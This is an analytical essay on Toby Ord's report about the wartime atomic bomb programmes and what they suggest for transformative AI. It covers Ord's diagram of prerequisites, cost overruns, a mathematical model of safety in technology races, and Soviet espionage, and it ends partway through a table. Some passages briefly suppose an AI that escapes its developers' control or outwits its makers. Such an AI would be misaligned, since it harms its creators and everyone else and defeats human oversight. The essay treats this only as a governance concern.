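# Toby Ord's Lessons from the Atomic Bomb for Transformative AI

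## What the report covers and how it argues from one case

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) examines the years from 1939 to 1945. In that period, five countries investigated whether a bomb could draw its energy from the atomic nucleus, and one of them, the United States, built such bombs and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Ord wrote the report to help people who are preparing for the next *transformative technology*, which he defines as one that "changes the shape of human affairs". His candidates are artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

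Ord is a philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's long-term future. He wrote the report at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published it in November 2022. He now sits on the centre's board, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Dr Toby Ord*. The report's history ends in August 1945, and Ord leaves the Cold War for a possible second report of about the same length. That report would include the Baruch Plan, the failed US proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

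Ord probably wrote much of the text several years before it was published. He converts costs into 2016 dollars, his web references have access dates from early 2016, and he describes discussions at a 2015 conference as recent. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the postwar negotiations, thanks him for examining the earlier period, and it appeared twenty months before his report. So he probably wrote most of his remarks on AI well before ChatGPT.

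Ord's report is more than forty pages long but mentions AI by name in only a handful of passages: the introduction, some advice on when to do safety work (research on keeping a powerful AI system under control and acting as intended), a question about how much one person can do to prevent a catastrophe, a note on the word "conservative", and a discussion of technological races. The rest covers the history of the atomic bomb, and how much of that history applies to AI depends on how Ord argues from it.

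### Fission, chain reactions and two kinds of bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, splits a uranium nucleus. Splitting one nucleus releases only a minute amount of energy, and Ord estimates that this had to be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude. A chain reaction can do this because each fission releases more neutrons. If on average more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. If the number doubles at every step, 67 steps are enough to get from one fission to 10<sup>20</sup>. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew of a process that could sustain one. After the news of fission came out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility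 within about a week.

Natural uranium will not explode, because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind a bomb can use. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. One route to a bomb is to separate the two, which is called isotope separation. This takes enormous factories because the two are chemically identical, but with enough uranium-235, the weapon itself is fairly simple. A gun barrel fires one piece of uranium-235 into another.

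The other route puts natural uranium in a nuclear reactor, where some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it far more cheaply, but the bomb itself is harder to build. Reactor plutonium contains an impurity that would start the chain reaction before a gun could bring the plutonium together. The American designers instead had to squeeze the plutonium inwards with carefully shaped explosives, a technique called implosion. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost the United States about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

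Germany gave its programme moderate political support in 1939, and Britain did the same in 1940. Japan followed in 1941, with about 100 researchers. The Soviet Union officially began in 1939, gave the work lower priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and returned to it in 1943 with some 20 scientists. The programme in the United States, the eventual winner, spent three years under a committee that Ord considers badly run and under-resourced, with a budget of $15 million for the whole period. In July 1941 a secret British committee code-named MAUD judged a uranium bomb practicable, but the head of the American committee, Lyman Briggs, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had answered.

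The atomic bomb effort became a major commitment in September 1942, when Leslie Groves took over as project leader and the work received a top priority rating. Ord uses the name Manhattan Project only for the three years after that, which cost $1.8 billion, more than a hundred times as much as the three years before.

### The diagram of prerequisites

Ord arranges everything a country needed into a diagram of nested boxes. Boxes in a vertical stack are all necessary. Boxes side by side are alternatives, of which one is enough. Written out as a set of logical conditions, and slightly simplified, the diagram amounts to this:

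- **Atomic bomb:** fission *and* the chain reaction *and* major political commitment *and* (a uranium-235 bomb *or* a plutonium bomb).
- **Uranium-235 bomb:** the idea of using fast neutrons *and* natural uranium *and* (centrifuges *or* electromagnetic separation *or* gaseous diffusion) *and* a gun-type design.
- **Plutonium bomb:** the idea of using plutonium *and* an efficient reactor layout *and* (a graphite reactor *or* a heavy water reactor) *and* chemical extraction *and* an implosion design.

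Ord also includes a fourth separation method in the diagram, thermal diffusion, but notes that it could not reach weapons grade by itself. That leaves five complete routes from top to bottom. He grades each box on a four-step scale, from "easy" (almost any major power could manage it within a year) to "extreme" (many years of worldwide science, or the largest industrial project in history). He bases the grades on how long each step took, how many programmes failed at it, and the details of the case. The diagram leaves out the order of events and looser connections, such as how reactor experiments helped people design the uranium bomb.

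Its main use is to separate two kinds of failure. When a programme lacks a necessary item, it stops and the people running it know why, but a programme that wrongly rules out an alternative can continue for years on a worse route without anyone noticing. For two years the Americans considered only slow neutrons for a uranium-235 bomb, until the British corrected them. Such a bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the uranium had reacted. Soviet physicists assumed that a reactor needed an even mixture of uranium and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons down), and concluded that no reactor would run on natural uranium. American and Soviet engineers gave up on centrifuges, but small teams got them working after the war with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. None of the missed steps was very hard. Ord advises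 re-checking any assumption that rules out a whole branch. The Americans also protected themselves more crudely by pursuing every branch they knew of at the same time, because they had less time to spare than money.

Ord also distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Scientific work took only 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but that share badly understates how much depended on it. No country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war at any price. The nearest parallel in AI might be the division between research ideas and computing power, though Ord does not make this comparison.

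### A closed branch: the case of graphite

The graphite story is the best example of how the diagram works and how it can mislead. A reactor's moderator has to slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen. In Ord's account, British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because of impurities in their samples, and rejected it. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered theirs. They turned to heavy water instead and depended on a plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

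In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the German wartime papers and recalculated the results. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen let neutrons spread through a sphere of Siemens graphite and put its absorption at 9.2 millibarns, a unit for how readily nuclei capture neutrons. Bothe then burned some of the graphite to measure how much of the absorption came from impurities. The ash accounted for only 1.7 millibarns, which left 7.5 for the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. The true figure for pure carbon is about 3.2. The graphite had contained boron, a very strong absorber, but part of the boron escapes as vapour when graphite burns. Fermi faced the same puzzle in New York that month.

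The record supports Ord up to this point. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within a few months, and a German army review of February 1942 acknowledged it. The army gave up on graphite anyway because it saw no practical way to make a purer kind. By Park and colleagues' reconstruction, the Siemens graphite did have an absorption cross-section of about 7.7 millibarns, against 4.1 for the new grade that American industry made for Fermi's first working reactor. The American graphite absorbed less largely because it was made from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

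If this is right, Ord has put Germany's failure in the wrong part of his diagram, which separates understanding graphite from acquiring it. He treats acquiring it as relatively easy, but for Germany that was the real obstacle, and repeating Bothe's measurement would not have produced any clean coke. The dependence on heavy water was still a weakness, and the advice about re-checking still stands, but the Soviet mistake over reactor layout illustrates that advice better. The episode also exposes a weakness in Ord's evidence, because he takes most of his narrative from two histories by Richard Rhodes, who thought a mistaken graphite measurement might have diverted the German programme.

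### What the bomb cost and what people had expected

The US effort to build the atomic bomb cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. About two thirds went on building plants and one third on running them. Although the project was huge for a single weapon, it cost only as much as nine days of American military spending. Ord puts peak spending, in 1944, at about 0.4% of US gross domestic product. (An earlier passage gives one two-thousandth, which must be a mistake, because the total was 0.75% of a year's GDP and 51% of that was spent in 1944, or 0.38%.) At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand of the population. Turnover was so high that around 500,000 people worked on it at some point.

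Hardly anybody had foreseen how much the atomic bomb would cost. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that an explosive chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. Less than a year later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235 would be enough. The MAUD Committee (1941) turned the idea into a plan and estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. The committee put the plant's operating cost at $1.4 million per bomb, but Ord calculates that the actual cost was $97 million, about 70 times higher.

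These multiples understate the committee's optimism in one respect, because Ord says the British plant was to produce ten bombs a year, while the committee's opening statement gives a figure of three a month for the same money. They overstate it in another, because each American uranium bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235 as the British had planned for, which was more than it needed. Per kilogram, the operating cost estimate was too low by a factor of perhaps 12 to 14.

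The scientists predicted the bomb's power far more accurately than the cost of making it. Ord compares a predicted explosion of 3,600 tons of TNT with roughly 13,000 at Hiroshima, an error of about a factor of four, which he thinks was close enough for planning. Nobody knows whether an accurate cost estimate in 1941 would have deterred the politicians.

Ord is more impressed by the scheduling later on. The uranium and plutonium bombs fell three days apart after three years of separate development, which he attributes partly to coincidence and partly to very accurate planning. This is thin evidence of accurate planning, because the dates of the two raids are a poor guide to when each branch was ready. The first plutonium device had already exploded in a test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

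### Two meanings of "conservative"

Careful people tend to make conservative assumptions when uncertainty is this large. Ord points out that "conservative" has two meanings, which lead to opposite assumptions. In ordinary science it means assuming that a result will not overturn accepted theory or have dramatic consequences, while in planning for high stakes it means assuming that the danger may be greater than the central estimate implies.

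Szilard and Fermi disagreed in 1939, when Szilard wanted to keep the chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take every precaution. They could have agreed about the probability and still disagreed about what to do, because Fermi was trying to avoid being wrong about physics and Szilard was trying to avoid being unprepared.

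Ord heard the same confusion in arguments about AI timelines at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Researchers who built AI systems made the "conservative" assumption that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety researchers made the "conservative" assumption that it would be faster. This passage is among the most useful in the report for a reader interested in AI. Its point doesn't depend on any likeness between AI and bombs, and would also help in a dispute about flood defences.

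### One case and five programmes

Most of Ord's other lessons depend on some likeness between the bomb and AI. He has three reasons for choosing the bomb. The participants knew from the start how important it might be, so the record is of people planning for a transformative technology rather than merely stumbling on one. Historians have studied it in great detail. And because five powers tried to build one, he calls it "something of a natural experiment", in which one can compare programmes to see which obstacles were the hardest.

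The third reason is weaker than it looks. A natural experiment works best when the cases are independent, and these were not. British results changed the American programme, American scientists corrected the British on graphite, and Soviet spies supplied Moscow with both countries' work. Ord doubts that the United States could have produced a bomb during the war without British help. The countries also differed in wealth and in how close the fighting came to their laboratories. The comparison can show where a particular team went wrong, but it gives little evidence about what makes a programme succeed, since only one had succeeded by August 1945.

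Zaidi and Dafoe face the same problem, which they call "n=1", in their study of the postwar years. A single large shock could have changed the outcome, so the outcome alone is poor evidence. They therefore look at how people took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies at many moments along the way. Ord's report mostly does the same. This method depends heavily on getting each moment right, though, and the graphite story is a famous account that does not hold up.

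Ord acknowledges that the comparison has limits. He grants that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies and open academic projects may take the place of national programmes. He also says that events might not turn out the same way twice, even under identical conditions. He asks readers to treat the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can hint at dangers and strategies but can't replace a map.

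Other writers think the atomic bomb and AI are less alike. Governments ran all the bomb programmes, whereas *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Klyman and Piliero add that AI has countless ordinary uses, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, aircraft could collect radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, but nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. The essay also contrasts nuclear security, which depends on controlling people, with AI safety, which has to deal with a system that might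 outwit its makers.

Two of these differences affect central parts of Ord's diagram. "Major political commitment" is a necessary box because only a state could have paid for the bomb, but private companies now pay for AI. The diagram also depends on a definite outcome at the bottom. It is clear whether a bomb has exploded, but people may well disagree for years about whether a given system counts as transformative AI.

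Some of the other contrasts are weaker than they seem. Klyman and Piliero say that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear technology and that AI has none. But RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, which governments settled through long negotiation. Ord's hope of avoiding an arms race is also disputed, since Klyman and Piliero list arms races among the things AI and nuclear weapons have in common.

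Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, offers the most systematic defence of the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Ord's, and found that many use the history in ways that don't require a close similarity. It can provide concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, and warnings about what failed. It can also make radical proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally radical ones seriously. She thinks it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She reads Ord mainly as a source of warnings, above all against relying on secrecy to gain time for safety work.

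This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the analogy outright because AI is software, but it doesn't justify everything Ord does with the analogy. An AI company can learn from Soviet spying that its secrets may leak, even if the two cases are only loosely alike. Ord, however, also uses the case to estimate that key ideas would escape in "roughly 2 months to 2 years", and such an estimate holds only if the leaks work in much the same way. Hatz's lessons from difference are also limited, because someone who concludes that nuclear-style inspection would fail for AI has learned this mostly from what they know about AI. Her review included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations, so it shows how people use the analogy but can't test whether they reason better with it.

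Warnings drawn from one episode are also weak evidence, since another episode may teach the opposite. Ord recognizes the danger of fitting too closely to a single case and names others to study. He suggests the space race, the code-breaking at Bletchley Park, radar and the sequencing of the human genome as examples of determined teams working under time pressure. He also suggests two examples of quieter change: the green revolution in agriculture, which involved much less competition, and semiconductors, where progress was gradual and spread across many firms. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds the nuclear model suitable only for AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored.

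## The fear of a German bomb and the logic of racing

Many of the scientists who joined the British and American programmes gave the same reason for working on a weapon they dreaded, which was that Germany might build it first. Their argument had three premises:

1. Germany may already be building an atomic bomb.
2. It would be intolerable for Germany to be the only country that had one.
3. The best protection is to build a bomb before Germany does, or at least as soon as possible.

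Frisch and Peierls made the argument in their 1940 memorandum to the British government. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They argued that no shelter could protect people from it on a large scale, so the most effective reply was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Britain should therefore start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack anyone. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes another passage, where the physicists warned that radioactivity carried by the wind would kill many civilians and might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

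In the memorandum's fairly modest version of the third premise, Britain needed a bomb soon to make a counter-threat. It did not strictly need the first one, because a country that only wants to deter its rival can finish slightly after it.

People later asked Frisch why he hadn't dropped the idea without telling anyone. He answered that Britain was at war and the idea was "reasonably obvious", so some German scientists had very probably had it too. He had good reason to suspect this, since a German had discovered fission and the German war office had started a secret project in April 1939. But the idea in the memorandum, a bomb using fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, was less obvious than he thought. The Americans missed it for two years, and Ord thinks the Germans probably never considered it.

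Einstein signed the August 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt, and he later regretted it. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

### Whether Germany was a real rival

Ord distinguishes between judging a decision ex ante, by what people knew at the time, and judging it ex post, with hindsight. He concludes that racing Germany to the bomb was reasonable ex ante. He also thinks the threat was serious even in hindsight, although Germany never came close to a working bomb.

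Ord's evidence is that Germany committed itself earlier than the United States and had enough industry, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. German physicists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb. In April 1942 they built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, realised after the war that this had been the moment to ask for a huge expansion, but the physicists did not ask for one. Officials expected a bomb to take too long to affect the war, and Germany gave up on a full-scale effort that year. Smaller reactor experiments continued, but an accident destroyed a prototype and the Germans never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

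Ord thinks the main thing Germany lacked was exceptional scientists. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left soon after Hitler took power, as did half of the German nuclear physicists cited by other researchers before 1933. Max Planck had warned Hitler in person about this loss. Some of the exiles, including Frisch and Peierls, then worked for the Allies.

The rocket comparison is the weakest part of this argument. It shows that Germany could have found the money for a bomb, but money would not have produced the clean petroleum coke that its graphite makers lacked, or protected an enormous separation plant from Allied bombers. Judged by what the Allies knew at the time, the case for racing doesn't depend on the comparison, because nobody in London or Washington knew about the coke.

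Signs of American work sped up the German programme slightly, as supporters of racing could have foreseen, so Ord thinks the race probably made a German bomb more likely. But it reduced the chance of a German monopoly, which the scientists feared most.

Einstein's regret can be extended into a broader case against the race. On this view, neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious bomb programme during the war, so there was no race to win and no German bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter. The project mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, since Congress would hardly have paid for such a project in peacetime. The Soviet Union then caught up in four years with the help of stolen American work. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, governments might have found it easier to agree on international control.

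The ten years and the more cooperative Soviet Union are both guesses. The argument also seems to rely on hindsight when it is applied to the decision to start. In 1940 a careful person had to weigh the chance that the fear was correct, in which case a murderous regime would have had the first atomic bombs. But one can still blame the Allies for what they did afterwards. They had founded their programmes on a belief about Germany, yet they made surprisingly little effort to check it with spies until after the Normandy landings of June 1944, and they carried on when it turned out to be false.

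### Would the scientists have stopped?

Ord guesses that some American scientists might have stopped work if they had learned that Germany had discontinued its bomb programme in 1942. The closest thing to a test is the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In late 1944 a British colleague told him there was no German bomb to deter, and he resigned. Officials pressed him to keep his reasons secret.

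The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project, and Rotblat is the only one known to have left on those grounds. Others at Los Alamos could have learned much the same about Germany, but they stayed. They kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested a bomb that July. By then the project had another purpose, ending the war with Japan. Some scientists had begun to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Niels Bohr had a plan to avert one, but the work continued.

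So the guess is barely correct. News from Germany might have had more effect in 1942, before the Americans had built the expensive plants and thousands of people had worked on the project for years. Rotblat's case is still a warning for anyone who plans to race now and stop later if the rival drops out.

### How a race reduces safety

The race with Germany was dangerous mainly because of the weapon it could produce. With AI, there is also a worry that a team in a hurry will neglect safety and lose control of what it builds. Ord cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

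Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

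Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each knows both numbers, and their enmity is 0.6. In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster.

The second team's options explain why. The leader's score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the second team can beat it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which makes winning worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raises its safety to 0.7, its score falls to 0.1, and the second team can win with a safety of almost 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 and losing only 0.28, so the second team takes the gamble.

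A lead of 0.6 would let the same leader be completely safe, and so would halving the enmity to 0.3. With a lead of 0.06, the chance of disaster would be 90%. In this model a lead lets the leader take precautions, so anything that shrinks it, such as spying, makes the winner more reckless.

The model's most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

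| What each team knows | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns. Only the first column fits the general conclusion, though, because in the second, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception when µ and enmity are both low. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones gamble, so a very risky winner appears only if every team is weak. The danger when all capabilities are public is that two teams find they are closely matched.

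### What rivals know about each other

Ord found a contrasting episode in the history of the bomb, in which ignorance of a rival encouraged dangerous research. After the first American reactor worked in late 1942, scientists in the US programme realised that reactors could also produce radioactive material for poisoning an enemy's food. They knew very little about German progress and feared that Germany might have had a working reactor for years. By mid-1943 some of the foremost atomic scientists were frightened enough to begin theoretical work on radioactive poisons of their own. They dropped it when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

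The model describes how carefully teams build a single technology. In this episode, fear of an unknown rival led people to consider an additional weapon. The episode doesn't refute the model, because the model leaves out that kind of harm. Nothing came of the idea, so the episode is better evidence that ignorance about a rival can be frightening than that it makes races more dangerous overall.

Ord notes that news that rivals are close usually speeds up a race, while news that they are far behind slows it down. He thinks it is hard to say which effect is larger on average. That depends on how often rivals really are close and on how people react to the unknown. He adds that better information before 1942 would probably have sped up the Americans, and that if Germany had known about the American programme in 1942, it would very likely have expanded its own. The safest outcome that year would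 have been for the Americans to learn about Germany's programme while keeping their own secret, rather than for the two sides to share information.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, refined the earlier model by adding luck, so the team with the higher score no longer always wins. A higher score instead improves a team's odds by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50. States gain more by cutting corners in a more decisive race, so the risk generally rises.

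This changes the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is still more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high and small leads settle the race, as in the earlier model, but it is safer when luck matters more. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. They also find that a race is more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side then bears only part of the responsibility for safety and invests less in it.

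Their historical examples are suggestive but don't test the model. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States then gave its own delayed satellite project priority and launched four months later, which fits the prediction that rivals speed up when they can see they are close. The Americans also believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build their own. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The model predicts that a state with a large and visible lead can relax, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

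Their atomic bomb example is also shaky. They cite the decision to test a bomb in July 1945 as a sacrifice of safety, because the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Ord, calculations made soon after Teller raised the problem in 1942 had already persuaded Teller that this could not happen. Decisiveness is hard to measure even for a race that ended eighty years ago, and for AI, people mostly have to guess.

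### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

American officials have called for a race despite the uncertainty about whether they are in one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described AI as the next Manhattan Project. The White House has since linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the wartime project, according to a 2026 Caixin column by the historian Adam Tooze, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"). Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

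*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI sooner than others. A country that races will avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and will try to slow its competitors. This policy assumes, among other things, that somebody else is racing or is likely to, which is the same assumption as the first premise about Germany. The history of the bomb shows how easily people can reason sensibly and still get that premise wrong.

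Horowitz and Kahn (2025) more directly challenge the second premise, that a rival's sole possession would be intolerable, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude one transforms its position. AI becomes more useful by degrees, like engines or electricity, so there is no single threshold to cross first. If they are right, finishing second is much less harmful than the scientists of 1940 feared. In the racing model, this means a rival's success is nowhere near as bad as a disaster, so teams have room to be careful.

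Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. This is a large concession because the people who most want to race usually have such a breakthrough in mind. A race to develop a technology that keeps gaining value also has no set end, so rivals could go on racing for a long time.

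AI differs most from the bomb on the third premise. A badly controlled AI might harm the country that built it along with everybody else, whereas a British bomb would not have escaped British control and attacked Britain by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which the players fear coming second so much that they deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe would be. A player that is sure its rival will go ahead gains little from restraint, because it will suffer the catastrophe anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Whether countries race therefore depends largely on whether each thinks the other could be persuaded to stop.

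Tallarita thinks some of the arguments AI developers make today sound much like those of the bomb's builders. He offers a partial list of reasons why people built the bomb: the discovery was inevitable, the enemy would build it if they didn't, states wanted it as a mark of national power, and people couldn't quite believe that the worst would happen. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists in the Manhattan Project, decided in 1941 that some country would inevitably build a bomb, and took sleeping pills for at least the next 28 years. Tallarita applies the argument from inevitability to superintelligence too, and infers that if it is possible, somebody will very probably build it. He admits that he can't quite believe in the danger from it himself.

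He is persuasive about the psychology, though he draws on the same history by Richard Rhodes that Ord uses, so his account doesn't independently confirm Ord's. But the same reason can be better in one case than in the other. Frisch expected Germany to have the same idea during a war for survival, and he wanted a bomb to deter a German one. An AI company that fears a competitor is not in that position, and it isn't clear how a second uncontrolled AI would protect anyone from the first.

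Some AI researchers have quit their work. Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon could tell the public that he left because he thought there was a race, whereas Rotblat, who left because he learned there was none, had to keep quiet about it.

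Even if the leaders of these companies agreed with Coxon, they might find it hard to stop. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project, since private fortunes and risky debt now pay for the dangerous technology. He cites Esteban Actis, who wrote that halting the bomb in 1942 would have left the American economy untouched, while halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring it down. The first claim is certainly true, because the US programme was still tiny for most of 1942. The second is a forecast about an abrupt halt, and a gradual slowdown might do much less damage. Finance is also not the only thing that keeps such projects going, since the Manhattan Project had no shareholders and still continued after the German threat had disappeared.

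## Secrecy, spying and the time left for safety work

In the racing model, a team with a large lead can afford to be careful. Ord doubts that an AI developer could hold such a lead for long, because the Manhattan Project failed to keep its ideas from the Soviet Union. He is arguing against a particular plan, which is to build more powerful AI first and turn to safety and control just before the systems reach general intelligence. His argument has four premises:

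1. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas reach a rival roughly two months to two years after the breakthrough.
2. AI developers will not keep their secrets any better.
3. A rival that has the key ideas will be only just behind.
4. A developer that leaves safety work to the end needs a lead in which to do it.

Safety research therefore has to happen alongside research on making AI more capable. Ord makes no more specific claim about AI in his report.

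The plan Ord rejects has some merit, because researchers can study a powerful system better once they have one, and weaker systems may not show the same faults. Some safety work will come late whatever anyone plans, so the size of the lead matters even to a developer that follows his advice.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, and two years later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ord finds that this had hardly any effect. Szilard tried again in March 1939, when he met Teller and Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish what they knew about chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Teller were against it. After a long discussion, Fermi said that this was a democracy and went along with the majority.

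Ord admires the vote as a remedy for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member will act, even if most of the others think it is a mistake. A vote removes that bias, but only among the people who take part. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which Szilard had also asked to keep quiet, published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The April paper showed that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, the *New York Times* ran an article about fission explosions, and German officials met secretly the same day to discuss the subject.

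Szilard had more success afterwards, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his graphite results. In May 1940 he persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back a paper on how to make what we now call plutonium. Szilard realized, though Turner had not, that plutonium's main advantage was that chemists could extract it.

Neither success seems to have brought much benefit. Ord thinks the silence about graphite probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice it. If Park and colleagues are right, a better measurement would not have helped, because Germany lacked clean coke. German physicists worked out the plutonium idea independently two months after Turner. The silence may have kept the idea from Soviet physicists, who learned of it from spies in 1943. Hatz reports that Katja Grace's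 2015 study of Szilard's efforts also found limited or ambiguous success at best.

### What Soviet spies learned, and when

Most of the countries spied little on each other's programmes, but the Soviet Union spied extensively. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Because Briggs had filed away the American copy, Soviet officials saw the British results at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and passed on detailed documents about implosion. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, noted that his latest batch of stolen papers was about 3,000 pages long.

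Ord doesn't explain how he arrived at "2 months to 2 years". His own dates allow a rough check, but the result depends on which date you count from.

| What Moscow learned | Possible starting point | When Moscow learned it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast-neutron uranium bomb is practicable | Frisch and Peierls's calculation, February 1940 | September 1941 | 19 months |
| | MAUD report, July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
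| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Fermi and Szilard's layouts, July 1939 | March 1943 | 44 months |
| | First working reactor, December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb | Theory, May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
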